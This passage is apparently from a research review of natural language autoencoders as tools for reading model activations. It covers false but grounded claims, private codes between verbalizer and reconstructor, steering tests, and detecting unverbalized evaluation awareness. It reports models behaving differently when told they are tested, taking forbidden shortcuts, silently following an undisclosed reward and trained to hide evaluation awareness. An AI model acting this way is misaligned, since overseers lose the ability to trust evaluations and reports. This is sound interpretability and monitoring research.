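In the simplest experiment, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. The sentence disappeared completely within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, so the verbalizer earned more reward by using the space for something else.

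They next had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. This took slightly longer to remove, with mentions of Carthage falling to 9% of explanations after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200.

For the last experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. Claude described an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and gave their origin as fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers later had Claude Opus 4.8 judge which of the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, with partial credit for claims that were partly right.

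| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites this result as a real example of the gap its proof allows between reconstruction and readability.

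One reason may be that Claude's false statements still depended on the text. A false claim about where arpilleras come from helps to identify the text, because only a text about arpilleras would lead to it. Claude also nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, and those words seem to matter most for reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each normal description, which concerns the final token, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67.

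Reinforcement learning therefore removes content that doesn't vary with the activation, but it can keep false content that does. "Travel guide" in the café example could survive training for the same reason as the Portuguese fishing villages. The experiments cover one fairly small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more plausible claims. But the Opus NLA's FVE in this comparison was 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so FVE doesn't rank NLAs by accuracy.

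### Grounding and truth

Dingeto developed a stricter version of the deletion test. For a claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, a language model changes that claim to an alternative and leaves everything else alone, which gives a new explanation $z_{\neg c}$. The claim's grounding is the resulting drop in the reconstruction score:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}), \qquad \tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h},h)-f}{1-f}$$

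Here $\cos(\hat{h},h)$ measures how closely the rebuilt activation's direction matches the original's, and $f$ is its average value for mismatched pairs. A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.05.

Grounding measures whether the reconstructor relies on a claim, not whether the claim is true. Dingeto examined both in small models trained on stories from a fixed template, where the facts are known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The activation came from a point after the story gives these facts but before it describes what she does next. The explanation described Mia at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell, yet it scored 0.94 for reconstruction.

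| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Forest", in an explanation from a specially trained model (drop of 0.32) | "Market" (drop of 0.10) |
| Not grounded | "Mia" (drop of 0.01) | "Shell" (no drop) |

"Paint" was also false, and changing it lowered the reconstruction score by 0.14, more than changing any other word in the explanation. The activation could not have contained what Mia did next, because the story had not reached that point. "Paint" would have been the best-supported claim under a test based on grounding alone.

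Dingeto also tested 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B on web text. Only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. These figures are lower bounds because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual facts. When Dingeto used the reconstruction score to look for a topic that the activation was known to encode, the method found it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the 2.1% would rise to about 7.5%, which is still low.

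The result depends on careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried often rewrote nearby material along with the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The model used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Linear probes recovered only about 6% of specific facts, after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the gist of the text. Dingeto takes this as evidence that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. "Missing" is too strong in one sense, since an activation almost always identifies the text it came from. It is safer to conclude that linear tools can't read most of these facts and that the verbalizer's claims about them help the reconstructor little. Many of those claims are therefore likely to be guesses.

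Dingeto tried two training methods that rewarded the verbalizer for making grounded claims. Both improved the score used in training, but a separate test of individual claims showed no clear improvement. The verbalizers had mostly learned to merge and rearrange their sentences in ways that raised the score.

### Private codes

False claims such as "market" can become grounded because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. The verbalizer may start to write "market" whenever the activation contains some other information, and the reconstructor can learn what the word stands for. Dingeto calls false wording a private code when the reconstructor relies on it because of a convention it shares only with its own verbalizer. The term doesn't imply that either model intends to hide anything.

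Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three with the stories and two with invented marketplace transactions. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of claims that were grounded was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

To check that these were private conventions, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the first verbalizer's explanations. When this reconstructor was used for scoring, the share of claims in the coded parts that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, which would not have happened if the second reconstructor were simply worse.

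Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden coding in the Claude NLAs and found little. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then measured how well the reconstructor could rebuild the activations from the new versions. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing the explanations or removing contradictory claims lowered FVE more, but those changes also removed information.

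Dingeto's own tests on the released Qwen NLA had similar results. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of the original score. Shuffling individual words left 37%, and masking the content words left 4%.

These findings don't conflict with private codes in the synthetic stories, because paraphrasing disrupts codes that depend on exact words or their order but can leave codes that depend on meaning intact. If the pair uses "market" to stand for a forest, a paraphrase with "bazaar" or a translation with *marché* may work just as well. The paraphrase tests are therefore good evidence that the explanations carry information through their ordinary meanings, but poor evidence that their statements are true.

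The synthetic setting also makes codes unusually easy to form. Each part of a story has only 8 to 20 possible values, so the two models can learn a fixed set of substitutions. Such codes may be rarer in ordinary text because it has no such short list of values.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test for private conventions in NLAs trained on ordinary text. It passes both a candidate account $c$ and an explanation $z$ through a reconstructor and compares the two outputs:

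$$\cos(\mathrm{AR}(c),\mathrm{AR}(z))$$

Because both inputs are text, a reconstructor from a different model's NLA can do the comparison. For the Qwen NLA, the Gemma reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private convention. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's, at least when the true account kept its original wording. But both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from close rivals even with their own reconstructors, so private conventions can't be the main reason for that failure.

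### Finding and reducing false claims

The easiest check is to see whether a claim recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim about the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Like agreement between samples, recurrence is better for catching details invented by chance than errors the decoder makes consistently. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' NLA mentioned "book" whichever secret word the model was hiding, and repetition would have made that error look reliable. Themes also recur more easily than details and are more often true, so part of the benefit may come from favoring themes.

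Choosing the best of several explanations helps only a little. In one of Dingeto's experiments, a language model with access to the truth picked the most accurate of five explanations from the Qwen NLA. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because there were few accurate explanations to choose from.

An independent reconstructor can detect private codes, which are claims that have meaning only for the pair that trained together. It will miss a false claim that no reconstructor uses, such as Mia's shell, and it may miss a false claim that points any reconstructor towards the right topic.

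Rewarding accuracy directly has worked better. For the 50 extra iterations that Bazzani and Mossing added at the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four sampled continuations of it, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. The continuations gave it a way to check claims about what would come next. The bonus was

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

where $s$ is the score and $\beta$ is a constant that made the bonus responsible for about half of the variation in reward. The gain in accuracy cost little precision: a rating of the explanations' vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

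Using such a reward throughout training made the explanations vague, as one example shows. The source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The second description is more accurate, but mainly because it makes fewer specific claims.

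The scoring instructions also limit what this reward can achieve, because claims that the judge can't check, including those about the model's inner state, don't affect the score. The reward therefore improves claims that an auditor with the text could check anyway. It may make the verbalizer more careful in general, but accuracy about the text is not evidence that it has.

The reward that Zhao and colleagues used to train their text-rebuilding model also measured how well names and numbers matched the original. Before training with this reward, a separate model could use the rebuilt text to answer only 34.6% of questions about the gist and 43.3% of questions about details. Four rounds of training with the reward raised both figures to about 62%. On clinical summaries, which were not part of the training, the method invented patients' names much less often than decoders trained on questions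 and answers. This is progress against invented detail, but the reward compares everything with the source text, so it doesn't encourage reporting a thought that the text doesn't contain.

A sentence from the verbalizer can be compared with the result of a probe, which reads the activation itself and doesn't depend on the explanation's wording. But the probe may also be unable to read the relevant fact. Dingeto proposes changing the target model's training to help keep chosen facts readable. During training, small linear predictors are used to predict those facts from the model's activations, and the model is penalized when they fail.

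Dingeto applied this to Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 64 chosen words. A newly fitted probe then ranked the verbalizer's true claims about these words above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for a version of the model without the extra training. The effect on the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of the verbalizer's reported words that were actually in the text also rose, from 6% to 44%, but the probe was still the better source.

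The reconstruction score did badly at detecting false words when Dingeto replaced true words in the explanations with whichever false words gave the best reconstruction. These replacements lowered the score by an average of only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for false words chosen at random. The probe still separated true from false words with an AUROC of 0.952. On the ordinary model, the corresponding probe scored 0.508, about chance.

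This protection covers only facts someone chose in advance. The probe had no advantage on other words, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. The protection would also be hard to apply to a claim such as "the model suspects a test", because the linear predictors need correct answers to learn from and there is no record of what a model suspects.

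For claims of that kind, Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the parts of an explanation that identify a state from those that describe its role, and marking untested descriptions as hypotheses. They also recommend reporting how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, and treating that rate as a lower bound for the claims no one can check. This is a sensible precaution for an audit, but the true rate for uncheckable claims could be higher or lower. An NLA might often invent quotations yet be right that a model is planning a rhyme, or describe every text accurately yet be wrong about the model's motives.

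## Whether changing the activation shows the explanation was right

Researchers can test a claim about a model's plans or motives by changing the activation and seeing what the target model does. If an explanation correctly describes a plan to write "rabbit", changing the part of the activation that encodes the plan should change the rhyme. They have used such causal tests on probes for longer than on decoders, and the work on probes shows which controls the tests need.

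### Removing what a probe reads

The French probe from the café example has the weights $w$ = (1.0, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9). To remove what it reads, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along those weights:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Here $w\cdot h$ is 2.59 and $w\cdot w$ is 2.15, so the activation changes from (1.2, −0.4, 0.7, 2.0) to about (0.00, −1.00, 1.06, 0.92). Its weighted sum is now zero, so the probe returns 0.5. The researcher then lets the model continue from the changed activation. If the model handles French as well as before, it probably wasn't using that direction at that point.

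The opposite test adds the direction to an activation from a text such as one in English. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both tests and scales the addition to the usual distance between two languages along the direction. It repeats both tests with random vectors of the same length, because any large change to an activation might disturb the model. Barez and colleagues contrast removal with activation patching, which copies in an activation from a text that has the property. Removal tests whether the information matters to the output, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior.

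The removal test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). They fitted a linear probe to BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

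Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries just before BERT's final prediction, so their test can't rule out that BERT used this information in earlier layers.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the removals and showed that the random control was essential. The original procedure this time removed up to 779 directions, and in two of the three cases removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. A method that removes only one direction per label gave a much clearer result. Removing the 45 directions for detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%.

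### When the model uses only part of what the probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to be deceptive and had it answer "True" or "False". A truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction reversed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction influenced behavior.

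They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. They ranked the features by how close they lay to that direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

| Features removed | Answers reversed |
|---|---|
| In both lists | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High in the probe's list only | 6% |
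| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that ranked highly only for the probe changed its score much more than removing the shared features did. So most of what this probe used was at best weakly connected to the model's answer.

It isn't clear that even the shared features represent truth. In one run of 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently push the model towards answering "True", which isn't the same as representing whether a statement is true. Tiwari and colleagues studied one model at one layer, so the percentages may not hold for other probes.

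*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) found the same gap when AI agents chose sparse autoencoder features for a concept. Many of the chosen features distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it, but only a small fraction reliably steered the model. When the concept was Portuguese, the features that four of the agents chose had no effect on any of six test prompts.

### Steering with an edited explanation

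An NLA makes it possible to run a causal test without fitting a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take an explanation $z$, edit it to get $z_{\text{edit}}$, and have the reconstructor (AR) turn both into activations. They add the difference to the target model's activation $h$:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

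The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

They first tried this on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end with "rabbit". In the explanation at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then added the difference at the line break only. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They say the steering worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

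Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus result may mean that the plan acts mainly at another layer, is spread over several tokens or is lost in reconstruction.

In the next case, a system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but NLA explanations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random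 vector did, and every answer was still a number.

How often the model gave even numbers was sensitive to small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and tiny numerical differences in the computation. The behavior could not be reproduced on Anthropic's public interface. The case is therefore an unreliable guide to how Opus 4.6 usually treats rewards, but the comparison with a random vector still holds within this setup.

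In a third case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA explanations with an attribution graph instead of an edited explanation. The graph estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the calculator and had gone back to that answer. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the reply than a feature for the calculator's 92.

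This is good support because the graph doesn't depend on the explanation's wording. But the graph is still an estimate from gradients, which predict the effect of a small change. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features chosen by gradient alone in the truth-probe study, only about 5% of answers reversed. The graph also supports only part of the explanations. They mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, and a feature for "ends in 91" isn't evidence for or against deception.

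### What the edit brings with it

The rhyme experiment seems to support the following argument:

1. According to the explanation, the activation contains a plan to rhyme with "rabbit".
2. The edit produces a vector that points from "rabbit" towards "mouse".
3. When researchers add this vector, the model rhymes with "mouse".
4. So the activation contained the plan to begin with.

The first premise restates the explanation. The second is plausible, but the reconstructor computes the vector from two texts without using the activation, and anyone could write both texts by hand. The third premise was true about half the time. Even if it were always true, the conclusion would not follow.

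For example, suppose two numbers in the activation represent how strongly the model plans to write "rabbit" and "mouse", and it writes the word with the larger number. With a plan for "rabbit", the numbers are (1, 0). The edit adds (−1, 1), which gives (0, 1), and the model writes "mouse". Suppose instead that there was no plan, so the numbers were (0, 0), and the verbalizer recovered the line about grabbing a carrot and inferred "rabbit" from it. The same edit gives (−1, 1), and the model again writes "mouse". Steering works in both cases, although the explanation was right only in the first.

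Removal would distinguish them, because setting the first number to zero changes (1, 0) but not (0, 0). In a real model, the test would subtract only as much of the "rabbit" direction as the activation contains, as in amnesic probing. This requires a direction that represents the plan and little else, which is harder to find than in the toy case.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They note that "mouse" was in the edited text, so the vector might simply have made "mouse" more likely. They consider the reward case stronger because the edit mentions a penalty but not odd numbers. The model had to get from the penalty to odd numbers, which they take as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind its choice.

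Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The experiment then shows that the changed state influences the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This reading seems right, because a sentence about penalties in the prompt would presumably also produce odd numbers, and no one would take that as evidence for an earlier description of the model's beliefs. The reward is also in the system prompt, so a verbalizer could mention it by recovering that text.

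Editing an explanation also tests very little of it, because whatever stays the same in both versions mostly cancels in the subtraction. The explanation of the couplet contained the invented phrase "Wearing my white jacket" before and after the edit, and steering still worked. This success can therefore support at most the claim about the rabbit.

### Borrowing a vector from another problem

The researchers who gave competition mathematics problems to Gemma 3 27B tried to correct its errors by editing explanations. Their most successful example was the problem about $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$, where Gemma had answered 561 instead of 6. They replaced the explanation's mentions of pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers with mentions of powers of two that have composite neighbors, and steered with the difference. Gemma then answered correctly. The new wording didn't contain the answer, so it looked as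 though the explanation had identified the misunderstanding and the edit had corrected it.

The researchers selected 65 problems whose explanations seemed to contain a correctable mistake or an irrelevant idea. Steering Gemma with the vector from an edit to a problem's own explanation fixed 11 of the 65 errors. They then steered Gemma on each problem with vectors from edits to other problems' explanations, which fixed the error about 17% of the time. Using the vector from one randomly chosen other problem fixed 10 of the 65 errors.

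On average, the content of the edit made almost no difference. The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they didn't share a general instruction to be more careful. The researchers suggest that disturbing the activation is often enough to change Gemma's answer from wrong to right. With Llama 3.3 70B, disturbing the activation changed the answer, but never to the correct one.

This result matters for the other cases because the single example looked convincing. The edit produced a specific correction, and its wording did not give away the answer. Only the tests with borrowed vectors showed that the correction might have nothing to do with Carmichael numbers. The reward experiment used a random vector as a control but not a borrowed one, such as the difference between "long answers are rewarded" and "long answers are penalized".

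### Edits at moments of doubt

A more controlled experiment uses reasoning models' tendency to stop and check their work. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3 1.7B and applied it to 200 correct solutions. In each solution, Vitenko chose one paragraph break before an ordinary step and one before a paragraph beginning with "Wait". Vitenko replaced the last part of the NLA explanation, which predicts what comes next, with a prediction that the model would either double-check or continue, then added the difference to the activation once at a strength of 0.25.

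| Added at the paragraph break | Doubt follows, before an ordinary step | Doubt follows, before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the predicted direction where there was room to move, and each served as a mismatched control for the other. This supports the claim that an edit's meaning matters better than the rhyme example does. The low strength mattered because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

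But Vitenko inserted the same two sentences into every explanation, whatever it had originally predicted. The edits might therefore work just as well on inaccurate explanations. One explanation in the study quoted a sentence that the solution didn't contain. Vitenko notes that no one has tested whether the reconstructor would produce an equally good vector from text written by hand instead of by the verbalizer. If it did, the steering would be evidence only about the reconstructor.

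Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation's accuracy. Vitenko averaged the vectors from 35 breaks in one solution and added the average throughout new solutions. The continuation edit shortened answers to grade-school problems by 45.8%, but the doubt edit produced no clear change in the number of doubting paragraphs at any of three strengths. Reversing the continuation vector raised the average number of doubting paragraphs from 28.7 to 53.2, so the behavior itself could be increased. All 35 breaks came just before the model expressed doubt, so the activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was meant to add.

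### Changing the activation first

Researchers can also put known content into an activation and check whether the explanation reports it. Bazzani and Mossing made vectors for 58 concepts from pairs of passages written for this purpose. They added each vector to Qwen3 8B's activations at layer 12 while the model read 48 unrelated documents. They then let the model compute its later layers and had an NLA describe the result. They left out xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones.

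Adding a concept to the activation avoids the main weakness of edited explanations, because the researchers know what they added and the verbalizer has to find it. The concept isn't in the document, so the verbalizer can't get it by recovering the text. The standard NLA reads layer 24, but it named the concepts more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. So a concept may be present in an earlier layer but missing from the explanation.

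The test measures whether a verbalizer can report a certain kind of content, not whether any particular explanation is right. The added vectors were about as long as a typical activation at that layer, but the signal from a passing suspicion or half-formed plan in the model could be much weaker and harder to report.

### What a convincing test needs

Šekrst and Geld propose a lightweight procedure for checking explanations. An auditor edits one claim about what a state does and runs both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the claim remains unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and checks whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This is a useful filter, but a false claim can pass both stages. The reconstructor may respond to the claim's wording,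 and steering with the resulting difference may then cause the predicted behavior even though the original state doesn't.

An auditor could make the test stricter by predicting an answer that doesn't appear in the edit. In earlier work, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it seemed to identify Texas first and then Austin. When researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An auditor could similarly change "Texas" to "California" in an NLA explanation and record the prediction "Sacramento" before running the model. Making the edit's own words more likely would not be enough to produce that answer.

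The auditor would then compare the result with those from random vectors of the same length and from vectors based on unrelated edits. The auditor would also try two hand-written sentences about Texas and California, without using the verbalizer's explanation. If the hand-written sentences worked equally well, the steering would give no reason to trust what the verbalizer had written. The auditor should repeat these tests on many questions, because a method that works one time in six can look impressive if only the success is shown.

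Even a clean result wouldn't show that the activation represented Texas before the edit, because adding the California direction might produce "Sacramento" from almost any starting activation. The auditor would also need to remove the Texas direction without adding anything. If the activation did represent Texas, "Austin" should become less likely, while answers to questions unrelated to Texas should stay the same. Removing the direction from an activation that the NLA doesn't associate with Texas should have little effect.

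An accurate explanation of why a model behaved as it did should also help predict its behavior under other conditions, and this can be tested without steering. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tested several tools that read activations, including NLAs. Compared with reading the transcript alone, none of the tools improved predictions of whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

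## Trusting evaluation results obtained with these tools

Evaluation awareness matters because a model can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to elicit one. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

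These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. The added line told the model about the test, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Fable 5.2 recognizes the test unaided. Effects also differ between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers.

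### Why self-report is not enough

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about a test. This method can be misleading. The same paper quotes figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5%.

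Asking a model whether it is being tested also has problems. The question introduces the idea of testing, and the model can reread the whole conversation before it answers. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would also appear to recognize more tests, so a detection rate means little unless we also know how often the model says "yes" about ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the model might lie. They suggest that a verbalizer could report honestly even then, because its training rewards a full description of the activation. That is a good reason to try reading activations, although the verbalizer's report could be honest and still be wrong.

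### Fifty activations from each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. Another model graded the explanations, and a transcript was flagged if at least one explanation referred to a test or benchmark.

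For comparison, they applied the method to 50 ordinary coding conversations from inside Anthropic. It flagged two, or 4%, which they treat as an approximate noise floor. The method's flag rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate at which the model itself wrote that it was being tested exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation.

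No one can observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. The rate of awareness measured with the NLA was lower in real use than in evaluations. They also steered the model with a vector computed from prompts that mention testing and matched prompts that don't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the measured rate and steering away lowered it. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

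These results are good evidence that how often the NLA mentions tests depends on its input. Steering towards testing is the least informative result because it adds content about testing to the activations, and a working NLA should report that content whether or not the model suspected anything beforehand. Steering away is more informative because it reduces mentions that were already there, though it needs a random vector as a control.

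Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect a model's unverbalized awareness that it is being tested, but they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They also call the rule of flagging on any one of 50 tokens arbitrary.

### A belief about testing or a test-like format

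Šekrst and Geld suggest that the state might instead represent an artificial prompt or benchmark formatting, and either alternative would fit the results of all three changes equally well. For instance, the rewritten chemistry question no longer has lettered options or exam phrasing, so a measure of format should fall along with a measure of suspicion. Devbunova's probes tracked format in this way and wrongly classified reformatted chat messages as tests.

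Some of the explanations that the grader counted as aware, read literally, describe the format of the prompt. "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" each name a benchmark, but either could be true when a student pastes a practice question into a chat. The grader did not count "Indian chemistry exam format", so in these cases it distinguished benchmarks from other exams. Neither kind of description states that the model thinks someone is testing it, though "This is a safety evaluation context" comes closer.

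The verbalizer may also have recovered text from the activations and inferred from it that the scenario was a test. If a second model that read only the text up to the same token mentioned tests in the same transcripts at the same rate, an auditor would learn little from the NLA's mentions that they couldn't learn from the text.

### How rare errors add up

Flagging a transcript on one mention in 50 greatly magnifies small error rates. If a fraction $p$ of explanations wrongly mention a test, and these errors are independent, the method flags

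$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

of the transcripts in which the model suspects nothing. Requiring two mentions instead of one helps considerably:

| Explanations that wrongly mention a test | Transcripts with at least one mention | Transcripts with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 4% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 39% | 8.9% |

A false mention in only about one explanation in 1,250 is therefore enough to produce a noise floor of 4%. NLAs make false claims far more often than that, though few of those claims are about tests.

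The researchers measured the floor on coding conversations, but the evaluations contain different text. Suppose the verbalizer wrongly mentions a benchmark in 0.08% of explanations of ordinary coding, and in 1% of explanations of exam-like questions because benchmarks contain similar questions. The method would then flag 4% of the coding conversations and 39% of the exam transcripts, even if the target model did not represent either as a test. A fairer floor would come from real conversations that look like tests. Anthropic's comparison with user traffic flagged as harmful partly does this for the alignment evaluations, but not for exam questions.

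The floor is also uncertain because it is based on only two flagged conversations out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% or 7% may therefore not differ from ordinary coding. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. The NLA may have described their topic correctly, in which case the mistake was to count that description as a sign that the model thought it was being evaluated.

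Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since 50 activations from one transcript share much of their content. If mentions of a test cluster in a few transcripts, the method flags fewer transcripts at the same average error rate. In the extreme case, all the explanations for 4% of transcripts mention a test and none of the explanations for the rest do. The method still flags those 4%, but an auditor would interpret the result very differently from one produced by scattered errors. Reporting how many of the 50 explanations mention a test would distinguish the two cases.

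Sampling can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed in writing. If the model states its suspicion in 100 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of those 100 only about 64% of the time. The NLA also failed to mention awareness at tokens right next to the written remark, so more sampling would not entirely solve the problem.

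The best position to read may be outside the response. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named a model's secret word far more often at the start of its turn than anywhere else. But when a model invented a fact, explanations were about equally likely to indicate this at any token of the invention. An auditor who doesn't know which pattern applies should sample both the start of the turn and the response itself.

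### A model that marks its own awareness

The best way to check these tools would be to compare their output with labels that record whether the model recognized a test in each conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to create such labels. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on reasoning from which another model had removed remarks about tests and the symbol. The resulting model usually did not mention tests in its reasoning but could still add the symbol to its answers.

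The system prompt strongly affected how often the model used the symbol. With a prompt that only identified it as a member of the invented family, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding a statement that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while adding a statement that it was not lowered the MMLU rate to 0.1%. The MMLU questions and their format had not changed, so format alone does not explain the model's use of the symbol. Anthropic's realism edits lack this kind of control.

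The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that preceded it. They tested 10 linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian Lens's output, and activation oracles. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The best results came from the position just before the model began to reason. The scores below are AUROCs.

| Tool | WildChat (user conversations) | BBH (reasoning) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
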